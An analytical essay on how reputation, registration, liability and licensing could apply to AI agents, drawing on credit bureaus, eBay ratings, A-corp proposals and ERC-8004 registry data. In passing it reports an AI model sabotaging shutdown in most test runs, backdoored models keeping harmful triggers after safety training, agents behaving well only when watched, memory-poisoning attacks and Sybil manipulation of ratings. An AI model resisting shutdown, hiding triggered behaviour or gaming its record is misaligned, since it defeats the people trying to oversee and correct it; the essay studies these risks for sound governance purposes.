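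Someone still has to decide which changes to an agent end its record. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions is enough, no agent will have a record for long, but if only a new model is enough, an operator can change everything else and keep the old record. Credit bureaus face a similar choice when they match accounts to people.

Copying makes frequent resets easier to tolerate, because a widely used agent builds up a new record quickly. To be fairly confident that serious mistakes occur in fewer than one task in 10,000, an evaluator needs to see about 30,000 tasks without one. That would take 600 days for an agent that does 50 tasks a day, but about 43 minutes for one whose instances do a million. The same speed helps an operator who wants to build up trust and then cheat, so a record of small dealings should not count as evidence about large ones. If an agent doing a million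 tasks a day has a fault that affects one task in 10,000, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day.

Memory combines two conditions, that the agent remembers what it did and that others have a record of it. A credit file works even if the borrower forgets the debt, because the lender consults the file. Operators can keep logs of what an agent did, preferably where neither the agent nor a dishonest operator can alter them. An agent's own saved memory is easier to corrupt. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in 98.2 per cent of attempts.

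Hu and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a log does not make punishment matter to the agent, but their conclusion depends on what a reputation is for. The Guatemalan credit bureau probably improved repayment partly by keeping risky borrowers out, which works even if nobody changes his behaviour. A record can also deter the agent's owner, just as a steer's brand led neighbours to a rancher who cared what they said.

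Persona fluidity is the hardest to eliminate. A developer can train a model to behave more consistently, and a deployer can restrict what users ask of it, but the same set-up will still respond differently to different text. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. People can still use a record to estimate how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use, as they can with a doctor's record, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave when somebody is trying to make it misbehave.

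An agent might also behave well only when observed. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that researchers had trained to switch to harmful behaviour on a particular signal kept doing so after safety training. They go further and call agents' deception indistinguishable from genuine cooperation. The experiment shows only that safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but that is enough to make a clean record in tests unreliable on its own.

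### Companies also replace their parts

A company can replace its staff, managers, owners and products and keep its reputation. A new owner can lower the quality of a trusted brand, much as an operator can replace the model behind an agent. The Mercantile Agency still graded firms, and its subscribers paid for the grades.

Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people, such as shareholders who lose money, executives who face prosecution and employees who lose their jobs. This seems right, but it weakens their main conclusion, because the party with the reputation then need not have a body if somebody behind it bears the consequences. An agent with a known owner could have a reputation as a firm does.

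They also reply that owners will become harder to find. At present an agent usually has an identifiable operator. As agents hire other agents, the person at the top may barely understand what went wrong and may be blamed anyway. Eventually some agents may have no owner, for example because the operator abandoned them or because they pay for their own computing. Blycha and colleagues point to an October 2026 post by Anthropic's red team whose title warns that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Records tied to owners would fail for agents like these, unless banks and other services refused to deal with any agent that could not show who owned it.

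### Finding the owner and telling agents apart

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem of identifying AI agents into thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each act to a human being, much as "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who is behind an account. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that the law can act on the right one.

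In one hypothetical case, a household in 2030 lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap agents built on a third. Three months later, FBI officers arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's router. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection. Nobody admits to running it, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

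Even if a court identifies an AI agent's owner, it may be unable to prevent the next incident. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if the law could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees committed murder. Wal-Mart cannot watch every employee all the time, but the employee can choose not to kill. AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, so Arbel and colleagues want sanctions that work on the agents themselves. They stress that the agents need not be conscious for this to work, as long as they change course when a consequence would interfere with their goals.

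A sanction has to fall on the right target. Suppose people always blame Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, blaming Anna does not deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If the twins are content as long as one of them prospers, punishing only one does not deter them either, so the law should treat them as one agent. Copies of a model might resemble either pair of twins.

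The evidence on how models treat their copies is difficult to interpret. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models that the computer held their only copy increased resistance among those that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. But o3 also resisted less when the instruction mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so the results may reflect the wording more than any settled view of what counts as the same agent.

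### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would avoid counting agents by creating a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

Each A-corp has a unique number and a secret digital key. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permits to other agents. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. When an instance acts, it presents its permit, and the bank or supplier checks that the permit is genuine and covers the act. The bank doesn't need to know whether this is the same agent it dealt with yesterday. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the permits back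 to the A-corp and its owner.

Arbel and colleagues expect stable agents to emerge from this arrangement. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so managers will share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Careless A-corps will waste their resources and go out of business. Each survivor should behave as a single agent that takes damages into account, as companies do.

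Hu and colleagues argue that an agent cannot carry the fear of punishment from one task to the next. In an A-corp it would not have to, because the loss would stay in the bank balance, and an agent could consider it whenever it read the accounts. Hu and colleagues call the A-corp a constructive complement to their diagnosis, but they insist that it makes the owner accountable and does not give the agent a reputation.

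The prediction about survivors is still untested. Arbel and colleagues' online simulation shows models responding to changing legal incentives, which supports only the first step. Selection also requires A-corps to differ from one another. If most ran the same model, they would share its faults, and there would be few differences for competition to act on.

Limited liability is a more immediate problem. Arbel and colleagues would normally let owners lose only what they have put into the A-corp, partly to encourage people to use the form. Let *g* be what an A-corp gains from a harmful act, *p* the chance that somebody traces the act to it, *D* the damages, *A* its assets and *B* any bond it has posted. Let *V* be the value of the future business it loses if a registry strikes it off. The act pays when

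*g* > *p* × (the smaller of *D* and *A* + *B*, plus *V*).

Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 in assets can gain $8,000 by doing $1 million of damage, with a 40 per cent chance of being traced.

| What it stands to lose | Expected loss | Does the harmful act pay? |
|---|---|---|
| its assets | $4,000 | yes |
| its assets and a $20,000 bond | $12,000 | no |
| its assets and $15,000 of future business | $10,000 | no |
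| the same, but it can register again for $500 and win the business back | $4,200 | yes |

Arbel and colleagues rely on courts to make owners pay personally when they have put too little money into an A-corp or used it to hide fraud. This should help, but only after the damage is done, and only if the owner has money. The table suggests that A-corps should be paired from the start with a bond, or with a registry that can keep out struck-off owners.

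### Registers, permits and bonds

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law allowing companies of this kind, and that a bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" appeared in Delaware in July 2026. They doubt that legal personhood is necessary, since existing law can hold people and companies liable, and they worry that owners would use it to escape liability.

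Registration does not depend on settling that question. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts from the register of companies, which gives an address where each company must accept legal papers. Someone with a claim against a company therefore does not have to find the shareholders. She wants a similar register for AI agents and another for the most advanced models. If the law makes users or developers liable, the agent register would show which of them to sue. If agents become legal persons, it would list them and their assets.

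Hadfield's proposal would also require anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. Revoking a registration would then act as an "off-switch", because nobody could lawfully trade with the agent. Private registers could settle matters between their own members, but she argues that only a public one can deal with harm to outsiders.

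*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration for AI agents. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier creates a legal entity with defined attributes and legal protections meant to attract volunteers. The full tier requires a surety bond, money available to pay claims, and a contract that settles in advance how to resolve disputes. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and expects its information to let insurers price the risk. The plan does not depend on government orders, so it is easier to start, but operators who expect to cause harm have the least reason to volunteer for a bond.

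Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. A registry ties each agent to a responsible person or company and gives it a pseudonymous number, like a car's number plate. Someone harmed by the agent can ask the registry to trace it, but an ordinary supplier sees only the number. A fuller profile lists the underlying model, the tests it has undergone, the person or company the agent acts for, and what the agent may do. Suppliers choose how much to check, so they might ignore identity for a small purchase but ask for the whole profile before a large transfer. The system also has to follow agents that split, merge or copy themselves, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

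The workshop's numbers are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each service sees a different number for the same user. This protects privacy, but if agents' numbers worked that way, two suppliers that the same agent had cheated could not tell from the numbers that it was the same agent. Only the registry could connect their complaints, so it would have to collect them.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues, would do more than identify AI systems. An independent register would list them as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check each act AULA covers against the agent's legal instructions and could block the act before it happened. An agent's authority would travel with it, and its owner could withdraw that authority.

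AULA's definition of an agent includes copies that an agent makes of itself. For a register to keep up with these copies, registration would have to be part of creating them. A parish priest could wait a few days to record a baptism, but an instance that lasts a few seconds will be gone before anyone can register it separately. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits grow with the share of participants who register. They are describing their own design, and a simulation to test it was still running when they wrote.

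| Proposal | What the register lists | The check before dealing | What stands behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | a company that AI agents run, and its owner | a permit for every act | the A-corp's assets |
| Hadfield | the agent and whoever is accountable | a legal duty on the other party | whoever the law makes liable |
| Werbach | the agent, in one of three tiers | a look-up in a shared ledger | a bond in the top tier |
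| August 2026 workshop | a number tied to a person or company | optional, more for riskier deals | that person or company, once traced |
| AULA | the AI system and the people tied to it | software checks each covered act | the people tied to it |

Businesses have reasons to want one of these. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks have started blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. In papers for its planned share offering, Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the user or the business that deployed it.

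### The fair judge and the town, again

Milgrom and colleagues' judge heard complaints only from traders who had checked their partners, which gave traders a reason to check. The A-corp has a similar rule built in, since an act without a valid permit has no legal effect on it. A supplier who does not check may have no contract. Hadfield would use penalties instead. The workshop's checks are optional, so a supplier has less reason to make them, particularly when a stolen card or a bad order would mostly hurt somebody else.

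The judge's list also showed whether a trader had an unpaid judgment against him, which these registers mostly omit. A permit shows only who is responsible for an agent and what it may do, so an agent with a valid permit could have cheated fifty suppliers the day before. Revoking the permit would reveal bad conduct, but only after someone had complained and an official had acted. A register could fairly easily add unpaid judgments against an agent's owner.

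Hugging Face never made a deal with the agents, and neither did the defence contractor in the story, so no check before a deal would have protected them. When an agent harms people who never dealt with it, they need a way to trace it and an owner who can pay. That arrangement is closer to the medieval practice of holding a town liable for its merchants' debts.

The practice of holding a town's merchants liable for one another's defaults broke down partly because growing towns faced more reprisals over defaulters whom the other merchants could not control. A developer running a million copies of a model also faces claims over many of them, but it has much more control. It can retrain the model, restrict its use or switch it off, and a correction to the weights reaches every copy it runs. Holding the developer liable for all its copies therefore looks fairer than holding Florentine merchants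 liable for one another.

Some of the old unfairness would return if a registry suspended a whole model version. The travel firm would lose its booking assistant because a different deployer had given the same model dangerous tools. Suspending a single agent or deployer would spare the travel firm, but any fault in the weights would remain in every other product built on that model. A registry would need records on both the model and the deployer to choose sensibly between these measures.

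An owner could also register A-corps in whichever country had the weakest rules, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that governments can make registration a condition of access to American customers and to computing power. The wardens of the Champagne fairs relied on the same kind of threat of exclusion, which could work only while the fairs were profitable enough that merchants did not want to lose access.

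Blycha and colleagues object to AI companies running the register that governs their own agents, because nobody should judge their own case. A state register avoids that conflict, but governments can abuse their position too, as Philip IV did in his treatment of the Flemish merchants.

Most of this machinery would establish who answers for an agent but leave customers to find out whether it does good work. Customers have usually relied on ratings to judge quality, and some designers want agents to have them too. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, attaches ratings to an identity that an operator can keep while replacing everything behind it. Ratings have also always been vulnerable where it is easy to get a new name.

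## Open ratings and cheap identities, from eBay to registries of AI agents

On eBay, the online auction site, a buyer usually pays first and then waits for a parcel from a stranger. eBay tries to make this safe by asking the buyer and seller to rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a completed auction, with a short comment if they wish. In the early 2000s a user's score was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively, and buyers saw it next to everything he offered for sale. A seller with a bad score could register again with a new email address and start from zero.

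Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good score was worth. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, randomly chose one lot in each pair to sell under his own name, and sold the other under one of seven new names. Packaging, shipping and replies to buyers were the same for every lot.

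Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots he listed under his own name and 56 per cent of those he listed under new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 per cent more to the established name, or roughly $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The result was only just statistically significant. Some of the difference may have come from loyal customers, since his previous buyers made up a larger share of the bidders on lots under his own name.

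Bad ratings had no measurable effect on new sellers' sales or prices. The researchers used fictitious buyers to buy lots from three of the new names and leave one or two complaints against each. In 35 further pairs, the names with complaints sold 14 lots and the names without sold 16, and the complaints did not lower prices. Buyers had reason to pay attention to such ratings. Among real eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with one earlier neutral or negative rating got another in 2.5 per cent of sales, while those with none got one in 0.7 per cent. The researchers think most buyers looked only at the total score and never opened the comments. Another study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

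An 8 per cent premium is a weak deterrent for a small seller. One who keeps a $15 payment and sends nothing gains about as much as the premium would earn him on a dozen lots at that price. Cheating is profitable if he would sell fewer than a dozen lots before a new name earned the same trust.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how a community should treat newcomers when anyone can change names for free. In their model, people meet in random pairs and everyone can look up what each name has done. If both are honest, each earns 1. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

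Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round and new people replace them. If names are permanent, the community can punish a cheat by cheating him in the next round. He gains 1 by cheating, but in the next round he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. He has a 90 per cent chance of still being there, so his expected loss is 1.8, which is more than he gained, and cheating leaves him worse off.

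When names are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer. If people trust newcomers, he loses nothing, so everyone cheats. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for established members to cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers put up with it. They call this paying dues. Let *d* be the share of rounds in which dues are payable. In such a round, a cheat who has returned under a new name will probably meet an established member, who cheats him, and he loses 2. One time in ten he meets another newcomer. He then loses 1, because under his old name he could have collected dues himself. His expected loss is

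0.9 × *d* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71*d*.

This must be at least his gain from cheating, which is 1, so *d* must be at least 0.58. If a share *x* of the members of a large community leaves each round and mistakes are rare, *d* must be 1 / ((1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)) and the community loses *x* / (2 − *x*) of what it would earn with full cooperation.

| Members replaced each round | How often newcomers must pay dues | Gains from cooperation lost |
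|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

Apart from occasional slips, members of this community cheat only when the convention requires it. Honest newcomers bear the loss because others cannot tell them from returning cheats. They recover some of it later by collecting dues from those who join after them.

Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would be fairer, but newcomers to a large community would still be under suspicion nearly all the time, because somebody cheats, if only by mistake, in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better than dues, as long as mistakes happen and the population is large. The proof relies on the fact that an established name must be worth more than a new one. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer something from newcomers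 to established members, since the established members at least gain by it.

Newcomers do pay dues in real markets. People who traded cards for the game *Magic* online expected a trader without a reputation to mail his card first. The lower prices Swanson received when he sold under new names also look like dues.

An entry fee would serve the same purpose openly, but a single fee works poorly if some members are much richer than others. Suppose a dollar matters to a rich member only a hundredth as much as to a poor one. In the example, stopping the rich member from cheating and paying again would take a fee of about 111 units. A poor member would not join at that price, because he can expect to earn only about 10 units during his entire membership.

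Friedman and Resnick preferred identifiers that a person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each "arena", such as a particular auction site. They describe a method that stops even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to a letter the intermediary never reads. People could still use other names, but everyone would distrust those names. Applied to AI agents, the scheme would have to allow only one identifier per owner.

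### False names that praise each other

Dues discourage a cheat from abandoning an identity with a bad reputation, but he can still use extra identities to give himself a good one. Creating false identities to inflate, damage or escape a reputation is called a Sybil attack. Resnick and colleagues' use of fictitious buyers amounted to a small Sybil attack, carried out with the target's consent. The computer scientist John Douceur named the attack in a 2002 paper, where he argued that one party can almost always present itself as many unless a central authority vouches for identities.

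A better formula for combining ratings doesn't solve this. Suppose a registry has 1,000 members and calculates scores only from who rated whom and how highly. An attacker creates 1,000 false names and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the real members. The registry now has two identical halves, so the false name that corresponds to the best-rated member must get the same score. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a result of this kind in 2005.

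The attack fails if the formula treats some members differently from the start, for example by counting only ratings that trace back to people the reader already trusts. It also becomes impractical if each rating takes a lot of money or effort. eBay required a completed sale before anyone could leave a rating, so a false one took at least some effort.

### A public registry for AI agents

The ERC-8004 standard covers Ethereum and other blockchains that run compatible software. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* lists authors from the Ethereum Foundation, Coinbase, Google and MetaMask, which makes software for holding digital money. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It is meant to let an agent decide whether to deal with another agent it knows nothing about, without relying on a company like eBay to run the system.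 It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of a digital token. The token points to a file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and says where to reach it. The owner can sell or give away the token.
- The Reputation Registry records ratings. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can attach a file with evidence. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anybody can reply to it.
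- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the task and lose a deposit if it reports the result falsely, or supply a mathematical proof that the agent ran a particular computation.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. The Validation Registry was not running on any of the three.

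| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
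| Typical cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had never had a file attached, and nearly half came from transactions that each registered many agents at once. Some bulk registration was innocent, as when one platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed almost all of them on to separate accounts. The 3 to 15 per cent may still overstate how many agents were working, because the main count includes any valid file that declares a service, although Xiong and colleagues call the services "live" in their summary.

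### Why the ratings meant so little

A reviewer can rate an agent without ever having dealt with it. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings came without proof of payment or a link to a task. Reviewers might have been real customers who left out the proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked the payment records on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of payment that agents' customers normally use.

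The ratings are also hard to compare. By design, ERC-8004 lets reviewers record anything from a score to a delay in milliseconds. Hundreds of ratings on Base recorded revenue, typically about 1,600. Averaging only ratings with the same label does not help when reviewers use that label with different scales. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" ran from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so an agent rated 5 out of 5 by one reviewer and 90 out of 100 by another would average 47.5.

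On request, the registry returns a plain average of an agent's ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000, well within the range the registry accepts, would have brought that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 would stop this but leave a slower attack. To raise an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, an attacker needs

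*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

extra ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the typical one needed only one, at a cost of between 0.27 and 5.5 cents. On Base, the typical agent had received about 70 cents in payments, some 259 times the cost of the false rating. The sums are tiny, so this shows that an attack is profitable in principle more than that anybody would bother. Copying the whole pattern of ratings on Base, as in the attack on the registry of 1,000, would cost only about $330 in posting fees, plus the cost of the accounts.

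The evidence that people were already manipulating ratings is strong but indirect. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments and flagged reviewers whose accounts led back to the same source. Some flagged reviewers may be genuine, since strangers can share a source, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange. But many flagged groups also behaved like software, giving the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

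For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings did not always favor the agent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that much of the activity was automated "seeding" of reputations. They did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

ERC-8004's specification warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves it to others to build services that identify reliable reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. The registry was open like eBay, but it lacked eBay's rule that only parties to a sale can rate each other.

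### More registrations, the same problem

Registrations have grown quickly since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October. ASPERN, a website that tracks automated finance, showed 941,317 on an undated live page, but it does not explain how it counts and may cover more blockchains than *AgentValve*. Only 22 per cent of the registrations it counted had a readable file, and 683 of the 2,579 computers it tried to contact replied.

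Other work on the earlier months reached similar results. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found many registrations but little activity. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found that no reviewer had withdrawn a rating.

### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and proposed changes to the standard:

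- Hide agents whose files are missing or invalid, and give them no reputation.
- Fix the unit and range for each label, and define one standard label for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
- Require each rating to refer to a real payment or task, or at least show how many do.
- Make influence more expensive as the sums at stake grow, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
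- Group reviewers by who funded them or by a verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

Some of these fixes are easy, such as using the median instead of the average. If an agent has ratings of 90, 92 and 95 and somebody adds −155,000, the average falls to about −38,700 but the median is 91. Other fixes leave gaps. An operator could pay his own agent from a false account and get the money back, so proof of payment would cost him little more than the fees. Taking away deposits requires somebody to decide which reviewers were dishonest, and an attacker could fund his accounts from several exchanges. Grouping reviewers by verified identity would close more of these gaps than any of the others, but a registry that anyone can join doesn't verify identities.

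AgentValve replaces a single public score with a calculation of how much money a particular buyer can safely send to a particular seller, given whom the buyer trusts. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects buyer and seller. Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's agents. The fraudster can create 10,000 false names and have each trust the others with $1,000, but every route from an honest buyer to any of them still passes through that $20. The copying argument doesn't apply here because the calculation starts from particular people's trust.

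A payment ties up the trust along its route. That trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied and is permanently lost if he complains. A malicious buyer could therefore pay honest sellers and complain falsely to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by making him first earn trust through payments to honest sellers, and by limiting the length of each route. If a route can have at most four links, $10 of payments to honest agents lets him destroy at most $30 of trust between them.

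Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities and found that losses stayed within the limit. They built their trust network from real Ethereum transactions and invented workloads, so nobody yet knows how real buyers would extend trust. Approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which is a lot when many agents have earned less than a dollar.

The system also needs some "TrustRoots", agents that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A new seller pays one of them for its first connection, a fee that resembles Friedman and Resnick's dues. Relying on TrustRoots brings back part of the authority that an open registry was meant to replace.

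### Agents that remember, and records that do not last

Even reliable ratings are useful only if they affect how agents behave or whom people choose to deal with. Reputation worked in the RepuNet simulation, where agents formed opinions from their own dealings and from gossip, and could cut off partners they distrusted. Hadfield and Koh cite Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that language models of the time cooperated when they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but did badly at a game in which two players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Neither setting shows how agents behave when an operator can buy a new name for a few cents.

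An agent with a bad record may do better to edit the record, if it can, than to take a new name. Dues can deter an agent with 100 good ratings and one bad one from starting again, because it would lose the good ratings too. If it can delete only the bad rating, it keeps its standing, avoids the dues, and looks the same to a reader as an agent that never cheated.

According to Hadfield and Koh, the economist Harry Pei shows that when people can manipulate their own records, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. Erasing removes punishment, since a player can always return to the record he had before he cheated. Only the hope of a longer good record keeps him honest, and Pei's result implies that this is not enough for long-lived players. AI agents that store their own histories could have the same problem, because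 an operator may keep an agent running and edit its history indefinitely.

Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Pei suggesting that erasing or censoring records can benefit people who deal only briefly, and other work suggesting that it can keep buyers from crowding around a few agents with long good records. They ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should be blacklisted permanently. American credit bureaus drop most bad entries after seven years, but they don't let borrowers choose which ones.

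ERC-8004 handles this fairly well because the rated agent cannot delete a rating. Evidence attached to a rating is easier to lose, since it sits in a file elsewhere that its host can take down. A bigger gap is that an owner can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings. Friedman and Resnick mention a model in which the chance to sell a good name keeps its owner honest until he leaves, but that would not stop the buyer of an agent's name from switching the agent to a worse AI model.

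### What a network with a door can do

Closed networks avoid much of this by deciding who gets in. The nearest current equivalent for AI agents is a list of authorised agents from Fingerprint, a company that helps websites detect bots. According to Biometric Update, the list covers agents from OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore service and several smaller firms. In its marketing, Fingerprint claims to recognise them with "100 percent certainty". A website that uses the list learns which agent is visiting, but not whether that agent has behaved well elsewhere.

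The older arrangements combined admission with reports about conduct. The table compares them with eBay and ERC-8004.

| | Who can take part | What connects a report to a real dealing | What a cheat loses with a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | people with family or friends in the group | the writers knew the people involved | nearly all chance of work |
| Credit bureau | lenders that supply data | the lender made the loan | a credit history, and he must find a false identifying number |
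| eBay | anyone with an email address | a completed auction | the higher prices that an established name gets |
| ERC-8004 | anyone who pays the transaction fee | nothing, unless the reviewer chooses to add proof | any ratings worth having |

ERC-8004 differs from a credit bureau mainly in who supplies the reports. A bureau can expel a lender that files bad data, but nobody can expel an ERC-8004 reviewer, who may have no customers or reputation to lose. An agent's owner also cannot get a false rating removed, as a borrower can with a false credit entry, and can only post a reply next to it. Maghribi merchants had a reason to check a man's record before hiring him, because they had to pay a known cheat a higher wage. Nothing in ERC-8004 gives buyers a similar reason to consult the ratings.

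The open registry does have advantages over the closed arrangements. Anyone can read it, whereas Tappan's shopkeepers could not see their own entries, and newcomers don't need family connections in the trade. Xiong and colleagues could expose its faults because all the data were public, while outside critics of credit bureaus have usually had to work from complaints and samples.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests that an agent's identity should link its operator, the version of its model or software, the tasks it is allowed to do, its authority to spend money and evidence of its past behaviour. Someone would have to verify those details, and a customer who sees only the finished work can't. ERC-8004's Validation Registry is for independent checks of the work itself, which would not establish who the operator is either.

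## Licences, audits and incident files for AI models

Anybody could post a rating in ERC-8004, whether or not they had used the agent. A licence, by contrast, depends on an examiner who knows the subject and tests practitioners before they see customers. A medical board has to examine every doctor separately, because one doctor's pass is no evidence about another's competence. AI models are easier to examine in this respect, since a test of one copy with fixed weights, instructions and tools covers every copy that runs with the same set-up.

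### One examination for every copy

If an examination costs $2 million and the model then does ten million tasks a day for a year, the examination adds about a twentieth of a cent to each task. The examiner can therefore afford to be far more thorough than a medical board.

A model's failure is also more informative than a person's. If one copy of a model recommends a lethal dose, any other copy with the same set-up could make the same mistake if asked the same question, whereas one surgeon operating on the wrong knee doesn't suggest that his colleagues will. The developer can look for the cause once and correct all the copies together.

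The examiner's own mistakes spread in the same way. If one in a hundred of the doctors a board passes should have failed, about 100 in every 10,000 are unfit, and most patients never meet one. If the board passes a single model with the same error rate, and copies of it do those 10,000 jobs, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is unfit and a 1 per cent chance that all are. Hadfield and Koh worry about such correlated mistakes because many firms may run the same agent, and its errors will not cancel out. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading probably worsened that fall, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

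### What a clean test can rule out

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an examiner has to estimate how often it fails. If it fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the examiner rules out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest failure rate left is

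*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day over ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 3,000 tests could therefore still fail up to 10,000 times a day. A doctor with the same 0.1 per cent failure rate who saw 20 patients a day would fail once in 50 working days. These are upper limits, and the model may never fail. But if the failure is a lethal dose, the examiner needs the 30 million tests in the last row of the table, which is as much as the model does in three days of ordinary use.

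Software can run that many tests, but somebody has to judge the answers. At five minutes per answer, that would take 1,250 people a year. Another AI model could judge them instead, but then its mistakes would matter too.

The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model go wrong. A sample of 3,000 has a 3 per cent chance of including such a conversation, while customers would encounter the phrase about 100 times a day.

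### After the examination

The result also applies only to the set-up the examiner tested. Deployers write their own instructions and connect their own tools, and developers release updates. If 5,000 businesses build on one model and its developer updates it every month, there would be 60,000 set-ups in a year, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 180 million tests.

A small change to a model can have a large effect. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained an existing model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Hadfield also points out that an outside examiner who tests a company's model over the internet can hardly tell whether the company later modified it, or which of its models answered a particular question.

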